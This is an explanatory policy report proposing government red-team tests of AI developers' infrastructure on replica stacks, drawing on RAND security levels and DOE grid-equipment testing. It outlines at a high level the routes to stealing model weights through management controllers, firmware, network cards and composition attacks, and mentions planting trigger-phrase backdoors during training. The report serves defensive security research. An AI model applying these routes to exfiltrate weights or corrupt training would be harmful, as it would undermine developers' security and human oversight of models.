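# Testing AI Infrastructure by Attacking Replicas in Government Laboratories

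## The proposal and the problem it addresses

A replica test is an attack on a copy of an organisation's equipment and software, built in a facility that the testers control. To test an AI developer this way, a government agency would buy the same servers that the developer uses, install the same software, connect the servers in a secure laboratory, and attack them with the classified tools it keeps for foreign targets. If the attack works, a foreign state could probably do the same to the developer, and the agency learns this without using its tools on the developer's network. The alternative is a live test, an authorised attack on the developer's working network, premises or staff.

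No government appears to have publicly described a running programme of this kind. The published proposals recommend something close to it, but not the programme itself. The agencies that could run one have mandates that Congress and the White House wrote for other purposes.

### Weights and the stack

An attacker's main target is the model's weights, because whoever copies them has the model. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, explains that they are the result of nearly all the expensive work that goes into a model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief pays none of that, but he does need computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per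 thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). He also needs to know the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, which he may be able to infer from the weights. He can then use the model with nobody monitoring him.

Weights take up terabytes, so defenders may notice a large unexplained transfer. But a developer can't keep them offline, because customers expect the model to answer at any hour. The weights therefore sit on machines that take outside requests, and their security depends on all the software those machines run.

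A model runs on layers of hardware and software that engineers call the stack. The lowest layer consists of the chips and their firmware, which is low-level software that is stored in a device and runs before or beneath the operating system. A server board usually also carries a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators control the server remotely. The operating system sits above these, followed by the cluster software that spreads work over many machines and the program that loads the weights and answers users. An attacker who takes over a low layer can often read or change what happens in the layers above it, so a developer that has tested only the top of its stack knows rather little about how secure the stack is. Developers buy much of the stack from outside suppliers, which weakens their control over it but also makes a replica feasible,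 since a government can buy the same parts.

### The attacker that matters

RAND also supplied the terms people use to debate how much security is enough. It sorts attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by their money, people, skill and existing access. Each class has all the capacities of the classes below it. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these classes, so a system at SL5 can withstand an OC5 operation.

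OC5 means a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. RAND describes dedicated teams with immense resources that tailor their research to a single target, and says even the most advanced states mount such operations infrequently. According to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), an OC3 attacker is a team of about 10 experienced professionals with up to $1 million, while an OC4 operation has around 100 people, a year and up to $10 million. The paper says a state at OC5 can commit 1,000 people for several years and spend close to $1 billion.

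RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 6 government security specialists and 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, and found much less agreement about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about weaker ones. The experts were particularly split on side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from physical traces such as a machine's power use, timing or radio emissions, and on whether states have ready access to large stocks of zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them, or working attacks on such flaws). Many of the national security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimates of OC5's abilities based on published cases will therefore be too low.

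A developer's claim to SL5 concerns the one class of attacker about which experts disagree most and the least public information exists. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo, who was also the first author of RAND's report, wrote that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against an operation by such an attacker. Nevo also noted that Google DeepMind then planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

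### Why the obvious test is hard to run

Testing whether a system meets SL5 requires an attacker with roughly OC5 capabilities, which only states have. Many companies already pay commercial firms to break into their networks (penetration testing), but Nevo argues that these firms cannot replicate advanced state techniques. The testers would therefore have to come from the agencies that carry out such attacks abroad, and use their real tools or close equivalents.

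Those tools work only while nobody else knows about them, and on a private company's network many people could find out. Monitoring software may record the attack, a security product may send a suspicious file to its vendor, and engineers without a clearance may start investigating. A foreign intelligence service that had already broken in might also be watching. Intelligence agencies say a tool is burned when they can no longer use it because its targets or others have seen it.

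RAND points out that states develop attack capabilities once and then use them many times, which makes each further attack much cheaper than the first. This discourages an agency from lending a tool to a security test, because it would risk every future use of the tool for one exercise that benefits one company.

The best-known American exercise of this general kind avoided the difficulty by not using secret tools. In the Defense Department's classified Eligible Receiver 97 exercise, held in 1997, a National Security Agency red team (a team that plays the attacker) simulated coordinated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the team used only publicly available tools and off-the-shelf equipment, and the defences still proved inadequate. They credit the findings with prompting the creation of what eventually became US Cyber Command.

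The Defense Department learned so much from Eligible Receiver because its defences failed. If they had held, the department would have learned that its networks could resist anyone with public tools, which is far short of OC5. An exercise of that design can show that a target is insecure, but it can't show that a target is secure against a state, which is what matters to a company with a serious security team. Banerjee and Aarne use Eligible Receiver as a precedent for government-led attacks in general, and it is a good one, but it isn't a precedent for an agency risking its secret tools in a test.

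A replica avoids the problem of exposure, because the tools stay in a building that the agency controls. The drawback is that the agency isn't attacking the developer's real system. How much this matters depends on the replica's fidelity, which is how closely it matches the deployed system in parts, versions, settings, connections and use.

### What has been proposed

Nevo's essay contains both halves of the idea, in separate places. Under hardware security, Nevo suggests that the government make either the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) responsible for testbeds where specialists would carry out "penetration testing, side-channel analysis, and intrusion attempts on AI hardware". This is part of a plan to move the government's anti-tamper and emission-control technology into commercial products, so the testbeds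 seem meant more to help hardware designers than to test any particular developer. Nevo does not say that anyone would bring classified tools to them.

Under a different heading, Nevo asks for the classified tools to be used in quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems. The NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would lead the exercises, and the attackers would use zero-days, physical intrusion and social engineering (tricking staff into giving access). Some exercises would start with an insider's credentials, to test whether the defences could stop a rogue employee, and companies would have to fix critical findings quickly. This is about as close as anyone has come in public to describing what OC5 would do. But four exercises a year is a lot of exposure for tools that depend on secrecy, and Nevo does not discuss how the agencies would protect them.

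In the same essay, Nevo also proposes that the Defense Department or the Energy Department fund or build small pilot facilities, which could house replicas. The facilities would run trained models but not do large-scale training. Engineers would use them to test individual SL5 components and train staff before anyone spent tens of billions of dollars on a full SL5 data centre. The pilots would also host sensitive government work, which is hard to reconcile with attacking them.

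While RAND's report concerns theft, Banerjee and Aarne focus on integrity, meaning that nobody has secretly altered the model, for example by planting a backdoor that makes it misbehave in response to a trigger phrase. To do this, an attacker usually has to break into the infrastructure and then interfere with the training. Few teams can do both, so Banerjee and Aarne split the exercise. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to reach the training data, computing clusters and development pipelines. Specialist firms, such as Gray Swan AI or Trail of Bits, would start from an assumed level of access and try to corrupt a model.

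In this second part, the specialists would attack isolated clusters, replica training pipelines and representative checkpoints (saved states of a partly trained model), because an attack on a real training run could irreversibly ruin the model and waste millions of dollars of computing. In early rounds, the attackers would have full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time. Later rounds would remove these advantages step by step, until it became clear how much defence a developer needs to detect and block the attack. Banerjee and Aarne concede that they are trading realism for safety, and say they are "not confident whether targeting test infrastructure is sufficiently realistic".

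One specific reason for Banerjee and Aarne's doubt is that training proceeds in stages, and a later stage may remove whatever an attacker planted in an earlier one. An attack that succeeds on one stage in a laboratory may therefore leave no trace in the finished model, and they admit that they do not know how to test attacks on the first and largest stage. Theft avoids this complication because a thief who has copied the weights still has them, whatever training the developer does afterwards.

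The testing would begin with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in the second year. In the third year, participation might become mandatory for developers with large federal contracts or critical-infrastructure status. The government would classify the results and share anonymised lessons.

Nevo proposes the right attackers but would have them attack live systems. Banerjee and Aarne propose replicas in order to protect the developer's training run, but would give them to private firms. The kind of replica test described at the start would have Nevo's attackers work on replicas like Banerjee and Aarne's, extended to cover the whole stack. Neither proposal suggests this combination, which is an inference from the two.

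### Who could run one

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the natural candidate, since it collects foreign signals intelligence and works on cybersecurity. In 2023 it announced an AI Security Center after one of its studies identified the protection of AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge, Quartz reported at the time. The U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* described the center as a focal point for best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks, working with industry and the national laboratories. An NSA (2026) press release of 20 October calls the center the Super Intelligence Security Center.

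Congress nearly gave this centre a laboratory. A June 2024 bill, recorded in AGORA, a public archive of AI legislation, as *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024), would have had the centre offer a research test bed to company and university researchers, with secure access to proprietary models if the vendors agreed. The enacted version, AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*, drops the test bed. The centre's remaining duties are to write guidance against attempts to manipulate AI systems or extract information from them, to promote secure adoption of AI in national security systems and the defence industry, and to perform "such other functions as the Director considers appropriate".

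An amendment enacted in December 2025, AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), brought the centre's mandate closer to this proposal by requiring it to develop guidance on defending AI technology from theft by nation-states and to identify the relevant vulnerabilities. The NSA's director may work with companies that volunteer and may provide computing resources. The law still does not include a test bed. Its catch-all clause would probably let the director build a replica laboratory, but the law does not require it. The 2024 test bed would have served outside researchers who study models, with no role for NSA teams attacking a developer's infrastructure.

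This could change, because the House Intelligence Committee (2026) announced in July that its bill for fiscal 2027 would "codify and expand" the centre's role. Congress passed the provisions for 2025 and 2026 as part of the annual defence act, and the defence bill for 2027 was stalled in early November. The House had passed its version, but the Senate had not begun debate after a procedural vote failed by 50 to 46 in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

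CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency. It too has a new name, and appears in the NSA's October release as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A House bill, as published on Bill Sponsor, would establish it in law and give it tasks that include evaluating the security of AI systems. That is broad enough to cover a replica laboratory, but a standards agency would presumably have to borrow attackers from an intelligence agency.

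The Energy Department's national laboratories have relevant experience from testing power-grid equipment, but their role in AI is limited in these documents. A Senate bill listed by govinfo includes a testbed that the department would share with NIST, but the testbed is for finding new materials. None of the laws and bills above directs the laboratories to attack copies of an AI developer's systems.

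In 2026 the agencies took on other work that is easy to confuse with this proposal. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order under which agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, as National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers may volunteer them for government review. The order rules out mandatory licensing. Under the framework, developers give the government access 30 days before they release a model to any other organisation, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The White House had finalised the arrangement by 4 August, with the NSA in a key role, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later that month, *NSA wants access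 to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

In these tests, the developer agrees to hand over a model, and the government measures its ability to attack other people's computers. A replica test would instead check whether someone could steal the model, which depends on the servers, firmware and software around it. A model's hacking ability doesn't show how well its cluster is defended, and a very dangerous model may run on a poorly defended one.

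## How a replica test would be run

No agency has published a procedure for attacking a copy of an AI developer's stack, so this section has to reconstruct one from related practice. The closest example is CyTRICS, a programme in which the Energy Department's national laboratories test power-grid equipment. Commercial firms do similar work on other hardware. The steps that protect secrets (dummy weights, a sealed laboratory, destroying the equipment afterwards) have no published model, so they are inferred from what a test with classified tools would need.

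### The system to copy

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST publication, divides an AI data centre into four zones. The access zone receives requests from outside. The computing zone contains the servers and their accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic. The storage zone holds training data and saved models. Administrators configure, update and monitor everything from the management zone.

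That is roughly how companies build data centres now, but an SL5 facility would look quite different. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give a detailed public design for one in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which they wrote for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from frontier developers. The standard is at version 0.1 and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

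In this design, developers train and use their most sensitive models on an "SL5 Network" with no connection to outside networks. All of the network's equipment is in Red Zones, which are rooms built to the US government's rules for handling classified intelligence, with radio shielding and no wireless devices. Black Zones are areas with no network path to the protected information. Within the network, the machines that handle model weights directly are in Weight Enclaves. Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run in these enclaves.

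Hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave, so that even an intruder who has defeated every other defense can't take the weights out quickly. A limit of one megabit per second, for example, would let out about 11 gigabytes a day, so stealing two terabytes would take roughly six months. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet chosen an actual limit, and they note that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

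The accelerators would have to protect the weights even from the server they sit in. Each accelerator would receive encrypted weights, decrypt them internally, and prevent the server from reading its memory. It would also reject unsigned firmware and prove its identity and software version to other machines, a process called attestation. Current chips fall short of these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on a protected area of the server's main processor, and commercial vendors don't claim that their products resist physical attacks. An intruder who controls the server might also leak the weights by combining approved operations that are each harmless alone. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current chips have no mechanism to prevent it.

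An agency would have to choose between copying the infrastructure a developer runs now, which spies can already attack, and copying a design that exists only on paper. Testing a copy of the planned design could expose mistakes before a company builds anything, but the plans are still changing. In July, NIST (2026) held a workshop whose agenda listed the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a CAISI framework.

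### Choosing and obtaining the parts

An agency can't copy everything, and it shouldn't risk a classified tool on a part that hardly matters. The national laboratories face a similar choice, and the Department of Energy's *CyTRICS Impact-Based Prioritization Process* (2023) describes their scoring system. Engineers rate each product on the damage a compromise would cause, how widely the industry uses it, and its technical features, such as network connections and complexity. Intelligence or national security concerns can override the score. The scoring doesn't depend on assumptions about what attackers can do, which suits a test against OC5 because experts disagree about what attackers at that level can do.

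The scoring method would need one change for AI. The engineers count only the direct effects of a compromise, so a management controller might get a middling score because it holds no weights, even though an intruder could use it to reach other systems. The department has developed another method, which ranks products by the strategic advantage that unauthorised access would give an adversary, and an AI programme would probably rely mainly on that one. The controller, the network card and the accelerator's firmware would then rank near the top, because a working attack on any of them could be used against thousands of identical servers.

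The agency can buy these parts, ask the vendor for them, or take them from the developer's racks. If it buys them through ordinary channels without telling the vendor why, the vendor can't pick out a good unit for the test. But the agency gets no internal documents, and its unit won't contain anything that a foreign intelligence service added to the developer's shipment. Some parts may also not be for sale. Guo and Tomlinson note that AI companies increasingly develop their own chips, such as Google's TPUs.

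A vendor can supply documents and engineers along with the equipment. Kleinheider (2022), in *CyTRICS*, describes vendors who help the Idaho National Laboratory configure a system as they would for a customer. But a vendor knows how customers usually set up a product, and a large AI developer may set it up differently. The vendor also learns which product interests the government, and chooses which unit to send.

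Only equipment from the racks shows what the developer runs, including firmware that somebody forgot to update, replacement parts and any tampering during shipment. Lending it is expensive because the developer loses computing time. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, that cost already complicates decisions about containing a break-in. Hardware in large AI data centres fails daily, so a developer could hand over machines that were already out of service, though a broken server is more useful for inspection than as a target.

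Rack samples are also a poor way to find targeted tampering. If a foreign service had altered 10 servers out of 10,000, testers who pulled 100 at random would miss all of them about 90% of the time. It probably makes sense to buy most of the equipment, take a few units from the racks, and check that the purchased and racked units have matching firmware. A match shows only that the machines run the same code. It does not prove that the developer built the deployed software from the source code that testers examined (binary equivalence).

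### Building, attacking and destroying the copy

Next, the laboratory loads the developer's firmware, software images and settings. Versions must match exactly, since a patch may remove the flaw an attack depends on or add a new one. Testers then record the system's condition, as the CyTRICS teams do, so they can later tell what an attack changed.

No real weights should enter the laboratory. A file of random numbers, with the same size and format as the real weights, is enough to test whether attackers can copy it. If the attack goes through the program that serves the model, a freely downloadable model of similar size is better, because the program can then handle requests normally. In both cases, the testers hide a marker in the file, and the attack succeeds if the marker turns up outside the replica.

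Passwords and encryption keys need substitutes too. The testers should create them with the developer's own tools, because improvised keys might be easier or harder to steal than the real ones. They can't replace the identity keys that manufacturers embed in chips, so they have to enrol the replica's chips in a copy of the developer's attestation service.

The laboratory must have no connection to outside networks. Much of the software is built to contact update servers, login services and time servers, so testers would build local imitations of these. They would also check that no traffic leaves the laboratory, since supposedly closed test environments have reached the internet before. The building could follow the same rules as a Red Zone, using the kind of shielded walls that protect weights in a data centre to contain any trace of the tools.

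Testers should place recording equipment outside the copied system where possible, on network taps and power lines, so that it neither helps nor hinders the attackers. They should store the developer's monitoring logs separately from the laboratory's recordings, because only the logs show whether the developer would have noticed the attack.

During the attack, the team records what access it started with, which layers it got through, how long each took and whether an alarm went off. If the team gets stuck, the laboratory can open the next layer for it, because otherwise one strong outer defence would leave everything behind it untested. The results must then show which layers the team broke and which the laboratory opened.

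A CyTRICS test ends when the researchers have documented the system's final state, but after a test with classified tools, the agency would also have to remove all traces of the tools. Guo and Tomlinson explain that malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk, so ordinary wiping may not be enough. The agency would have to rewrite every memory chip and verify the result, or destroy the boards. Destroying them is simpler and more certain, but the agency could not then return borrowed equipment.

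### Levels of fidelity

How much of the stack the laboratory copies determines what it can find out. No standard defines levels of fidelity for such replicas, but four sizes make sense.

| Copy | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Single part, such as a management controller, network card or accelerator | Can an attacker load altered firmware or read protected memory? | Whether an attacker could reach the part at all |
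| Whole server | Can an attacker get from one part to another, and from there to the weights? | Whether the network would keep the attacker out, or the data in |
| Rack with its network | Can an attacker move between servers and get data past an outbound limit? | Whether a stolen login or a tampered update would be enough to get in |
| Small cluster with its identity and deployment systems | Can an attacker turn a stolen login or a tampered update into access to the weights, and would monitoring notice? | Mistakes in the live configuration, staff behaviour, and faults that appear only at full scale |

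Identity systems control who can log in and what they can do, and deployment systems install new software across the cluster. The largest copy includes both because either can give access to many machines at once.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues already requires some testing of single parts. Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, a developer would test a sample to confirm that the server can't read protected memory, attestation works and the chips reject unsigned firmware. These tests check that the features work as specified, while a state's team would look for cases the specification doesn't cover. The draft also includes a NIST requirement to test whether data can leave the system, and lets the developer decide how often. To run this test on a replica, the laboratory would need at least a rack with its network.

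There appears to be no public estimate of what any of these copies would cost. Larger ones cost more and aren't better for every purpose. Testers can open a network card, probe its circuits and ruin several units before they find anything, but ruining several clusters would be hard to justify. Results on single parts are also easier to reuse. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) argues that testers who document every part in the same way can compare their results. An agency could test a controller once and apply the finding to every developer that uses the same model and firmware, though it would still have to check each developer's settings.

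### An example: attacking one GPU server

Suppose the laboratory has copied a single GPU server, and the attackers start with access to the management network, perhaps through an administrator's laptop. They want to use the server's network port to extract the marker contained in the dummy weights.

The team would begin with the management controller, which is connected to that network. Guo and Tomlinson list the kinds of weakness researchers have found in such controllers: leaked credentials, insecure remote interfaces, memory errors and routes into the main server. The team would try to break in with network access alone, and then with a junior administrator's login. If it took control, it could restart the server, change its start-up settings and install firmware, but it would not yet have the weights.

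The team next tries to use the controller to install altered start-up firmware, which has higher privileges than the operating system. A well-designed server checks the firmware's signature and blocks it from running. If the server does run it, the attestation service should detect the change and keep the machine out of the cluster. The testers record the results for these two defences separately, because the developer may have implemented only one correctly. If both fail, the team can probably take over the operating system.

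An attacker could also target the network card, which has its own firmware and, in AI clusters, can move data directly between the memories of different machines. Altered firmware might let the attacker read memory or send data out without the operating system detecting it. The team would test whether the card accepts altered firmware and whether a tap on the cable picks up traffic that is missing from the server's logs.

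Finally, the team turns to the program that serves the model. On an ordinary server, this program reads the weights from storage and loads them into the accelerators, so an attacker who controls the operating system can usually copy them during loading. On accelerators that met the SL5 draft, the weights would stay encrypted until they were inside the chip, so the team would have to break the chip's isolation or find a composition attack. The serving program also handles user requests, so a flaw in it could let in an outsider who had never accessed the management network. Because that attack has a different starting point, the laboratory would test it in a separate run.

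If the team takes over the controller and the server accepts altered firmware, but the accelerator's isolation then holds for three months, the developer learns that it has two things to fix and that a single barrier protected its weights. It doesn't learn how likely an attacker was to get the initial foothold, because the laboratory assumed it. The test also doesn't show whether anyone could have moved terabytes out of the building, because the replica ended at the server's network port. If the laboratory had to give the team access to the controller, the later results show only what a more capable attacker could have done.

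### What the developer hands over, and why it might refuse

An agency can test a commercial controller without anything from the developer. To build a faithful replica of a server or cluster, it needs the developer's software images, configuration files, network map, and list of parts and firmware versions. For a cluster, it also needs the identity and deployment systems and the monitoring rules. Commercial testers ask for a comparable package. Bishop Fox's *Hardware Penetration Testing Methodology* lists the product, its documentation, credentials and source code. Asking an AI developer for all its source code is probably too much, since Nevo notes that leading AI companies can have up to billions of lines of it. Finished software images, with source code for a few critical programs, would probably be enough.

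No developer appears to have explained in public why it would refuse, but some reasons are easy to guess. Its software contains trade secrets. Thiergart and colleagues count AI research and software among the assets that an SL5 facility must protect, because they could help an adversary develop comparable models. A laboratory with a copy of that software would become a target for the same adversaries. Configuration files and used disks may contain customer data, and contracts with suppliers may forbid the developer to share the suppliers' firmware. The test would also create a written record of the developer's weaknesses, which could turn up in a lawsuit after a breach.

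The developer's greatest fear may be that the agency will keep the flaws to itself. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in a widely used controller may also want to use it to break into foreign networks, and a fix would protect those networks too. If the agency kept the flaw secret, the developer would have handed over a detailed plan of its defences and be no safer.

A contract could settle some of this in advance. The standard CyTRICS agreement sets the scope of testing and the process for disclosing flaws, according to the Department of Energy's *Cyber Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems (CyTRICS)*. Kleinheider adds that the laboratory reports flaws as it finds them, after a review by the department, so that vendors can start patching early. An AI developer would want similar terms, with a deadline for the review. The developer could also remove customer data before delivery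 and let the agency read source code only on its premises.

In return, it would get a test it can't buy, run by people who know what states can do. It might also gain some leverage over its suppliers, who would find it harder to dismiss a flaw the government had demonstrated.

### How quickly a copy goes out of date

The replica would need regular updates because the developer keeps changing its systems. Guo and Tomlinson describe short hardware cycles, frequent model updates and daily, sometimes hourly, failures. Replacement parts may also come with newer firmware. Guo and Tomlinson don't estimate how quickly a replica would stop matching the original. As a rough guess, its chips might stay representative for years, its firmware for months and its serving software for a few weeks at most. A flaw in the management controller is therefore likely to stay relevant much longer than a flaw in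 the serving program.

After each change, the laboratory could repeat only the tests that the change affects, with an occasional full run in case an update to one layer has opened a route into another. This would be easiest in a Weight Enclave. The developer has to sign every piece of code that runs there, so it has an exact list of that code and could send the laboratory each new release when installing it.

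Other designs change even less. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that would only run trained models, with fixed software and one-way data links. A copy of one might stay accurate for a very long time. But RAND concedes that these restrictions limit general use, and recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Most customers may therefore never use the systems that are easiest to copy accurately.

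Chips change slowest, but their flaws are the hardest to fix. Thiergart and colleagues stress that manufacturers need years to develop hardware security features and must include them before finalising a chip's design. An agency that waits to buy the finished accelerator may find flaws that can't be fixed until the next generation. It could instead ask the manufacturer for early samples. These would match the developer's racks less closely, but the manufacturer would still have time to correct the design.

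## National laboratory tests of power-grid equipment

Since 2003, the US Energy Department's national laboratories have tested power-grid control equipment by attacking it in their own buildings, usually with the manufacturers' help. This is the closest civilian precedent for a replica test. The laboratories have published a fair amount about their methods and the kinds of flaws they find, but rather little about how often they find them.

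### The Aurora test

In 2007, Idaho National Laboratory used a computer program to damage a diesel generator connected to a power grid through a circuit breaker. Before the breaker closes, the generator has to match the grid in frequency, voltage and phase (the timing of the alternating current). If it doesn't, the grid jerks the generator's rotating parts into step, which can damage them. The program repeatedly opened the breaker and closed it at the wrong moment. According to EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, the mechanical stress eventually damaged the generator. The Department of Homeland Security released a video of the test the same year, which alarmed the industry.

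The test, known as Aurora, proved that someone could break heavy machinery by sending commands to a circuit breaker. It didn't show how many working power stations were at risk, which is much harder to establish. Power stations have protective relays, which monitor the generator and the grid and should stop the breaker from closing when the two are out of step. But engineers set the relays to tolerate small, brief mismatches so that they don't disconnect healthy generators, and the attack exploits that tolerance.

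The tolerance is normal practice and the physics is the same everywhere, so no plant owner can dismiss the result without checking. But an attacker would first need access to the breaker's controls, and different relay settings might block the attack. The risk therefore varies by plant, and judging it requires knowing the plant's settings and network.

A replica test would produce the same kind of argument. An AI developer could accept that its management controller was vulnerable and still say that no attacker would reach it.

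### The National SCADA Test Bed

Aurora was a single demonstration, but the Energy Department had already created the National SCADA Test Bed for routine testing. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems let control-room operators monitor and switch equipment over a wide area. The fact sheet *SCADA Test Bed*, issued under the Idaho laboratory's former name, INEEL, describes the programme as a partnership with Sandia National Laboratories.

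Idaho National Laboratory's *Common Cyber Security Vulnerabilities Observed in Control System Assessments* (2008) covers 16 assessments from 2003 to 2007. Manufacturers supplied hardware, software and technical support, under agreements that kept the findings confidential. A laboratory assessment lasted two or three months and took up to 900 hours of researchers' time. The testers studied the manufacturer's documents instead of simulating a blind attack, and they often started inside the control network, assuming that an attacker had already got past the outer defences. From there, they tried, for example, to change alarms or get into a database without permission.

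The programme's design included a second assessment after the manufacturer made changes, and the laboratory tested some systems more than twice. A replica laboratory should copy this practice, since it already has the equipment and a retest is the best way to find out whether a fix works.

Early tests found serious weaknesses. *Common Control System Vulnerability* (Nelson, 2005) described one that let an attacker deceive the operator and take full control of parts of the system. The laboratory had found it in several systems, and its testers completed the attack every time. *Lessons Learned from Cyber Security Assessments of SCADA and Energy Management Systems* (Fink, Spencer and Wells, 2006) reviewed ten assessments and found both ordinary office-computing problems and weaknesses specific to control-system protocols. The 2008 summary listed passwords sent without encryption, memory errors,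 missing security updates, and programs running with far more privileges than they needed.

Idaho National Laboratory's *NSTB Assessments Summary Report* (2010), which draws on 24 assessments, attributes most of the software flaws found to well-known bad coding practices. But it describes missing updates as a more likely way for attackers to get in, because the flaws those updates fix are public and tools to exploit them already exist.

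These summaries can't give a failure rate. Idaho National Laboratory called a flaw "common" if testers had found it in at least two systems. It did not say how many systems had each flaw, partly to protect the manufacturers' anonymity and partly because testers had not looked for the same flaws in every system. The laboratory also warned that a system could have flaws its report didn't list, since the budget never allowed a comprehensive assessment. If 900 hours were too few to assess a grid control system fully, a GPU cluster would presumably need many more.

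Most manufacturers changed their products in response but did not fix everything. Some shared the results with their customers, and others refused because they thought any disclosure would help attackers.

The laboratory has named a few of the products. From April to June 2011, Idaho National Laboratory tested Spectrum Power TG, a Siemens system for controlling power transmission and distribution, against targets that its researchers had worked out with Siemens staff. (This was a different product from the Siemens controllers whose testing at Idaho reporters linked to the Stuxnet worm.)

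### How CyTRICS chooses what to test

CyTRICS, the current programme, focuses on individual products and their parts. It began in 2018 as an internal research project at the Idaho laboratory and grew to include six national laboratories. According to the Department of Energy, the laboratories developed a standard testing process in 2019, tried it out in 2020 and began initial operations in 2021. Manufacturers take part voluntarily.

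The selection method gives each product a score from 1 to 5. A panel of engineers who have worked with the product, or one like it, rates it on nine factors, and a formula combines the ratings:

Score = 0.39 × impact + 0.39 × prevalence + 0.22 × technical characteristics

The impact score is the highest of a product's ratings for disruption to the energy supply, danger to people and damage to the environment. The prevalence score depends mostly on market share or the number of units installed, whichever rates higher, with a 20% weight for how long the product will stay in use. The score for technical characteristics is based 50% on network access, 30% on complexity and 20% on how much equipment the product controls.

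Two hypothetical products illustrate what raises a product's score under the formula. The first is a relay that could cause only local outages but has over a quarter of its market and will stay in use for more than 15 years. The second is a control-centre system that could black out a wide area for days but has been bought by only a few utilities.

| Product | Impact | Prevalence | Technical characteristics | Score |
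|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common relay | 3 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.78 |
| Rare control-centre system | 5 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 3.80 |

The relay scores almost as high as the far more dangerous system because so many utilities own one. Counting prevalence makes sense for a programme that protects a whole industry, since one discovery can lead to fixes at hundreds of sites. For a test of a single AI developer, prevalence would have to mean how many of that developer's machines contain the part.

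The evidence that the method works is weak. Three laboratories tried it on seven systems, and their experts agreed that the scores matched what they already knew about the products. The panels included no computer security specialists, and the Department of Energy acknowledges that adding them would change the scores. The panels also rate each product in an assumed installation with every feature switched on, which may be very different from how a particular utility uses it.

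The SolarWinds compromise, which became public in December 2020, exposed a further gap. Attackers had hidden malicious code in the updates of a widely used network-management product. Such software may not control any grid equipment, but it gives an intruder a way into thousands of organisations. The department therefore told the laboratories to account for products that would make a good first foothold. Idaho National Laboratory's *Prioritizing ICS Beachhead Systems for Cyber Vulnerability Testing* describes the features they looked for, including what a product does and how widely its maker distributes it. This is the second ranking method mentioned earlier, which would suit management controllers.

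### Taking products apart

Before the CyTRICS researchers look for new flaws, they find out what the product contains. They open the device, photograph it, and identify the chips that handle storage, memory, processing and communication. They then run scripts to identify the software files, which often number in the tens of thousands. Firmware is harder to analyze, and they mostly have to work backwards from the compiled code to discover which components its maker used.

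The researchers produce a bill of materials, a list of everything in the product. They check it against published flaws and test whether each flaw matters in this device. They also search for new flaws and write a working attack to prove that a suspected flaw is real.

The lists go into a shared repository. If someone later discovers a flaw in a small piece of networking software, the laboratories can search for every product on file that contains it. An AI programme could do the same, because servers from different brands may share a management controller or its firmware.

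The laboratories have good reason to make these lists themselves. In slides for a 2026 energy conference, the Department of Energy's *Energy Cyber Sense (ECS)* describes how Southern Company, an American utility, tried to gather the lists for 38 devices from 17 vendors at a single substation. The effort took 60 days and dozens of meetings. 60% of the vendors couldn't provide the lists, and several of the lists it did get were out of date. The lists pointed to hundreds or thousands of known flaws, but attackers could exploit only a handful of them. A replica laboratory that relied on an AI developer's inventory would probably have similar trouble, and would still need to test the devices to learn which flaws attackers could exploit.

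### What CyTRICS has found and disclosed

The best-known result came from the trial phase in 2018, when researchers found flaws in protective relays made by GE. Kleinheider links them to a public advisory, ICSA-21-075-02, which covers GE's Universal Relay family. Judging by its number, the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued the advisory in March 2021. That was more than two years after the discovery, though GE may have fixed some of the flaws and told its customers sooner. Utilities can tolerate such a delay because they keep relays for decades, but an AI developer replaces its servers much more often and might retire many of the affected machines before the warning came out.

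Hitachi Energy patched three flaws that CyTRICS researchers had reported: faulty checking of digital certificates, an insecure start-up process, and inadequate security controls. The first two closely resemble the attestation and firmware flaws that a team would look for in a GPU server. Idaho National Laboratory also lists flaws that CyTRICS reported to GE, including one rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity on the industry's standard scale.

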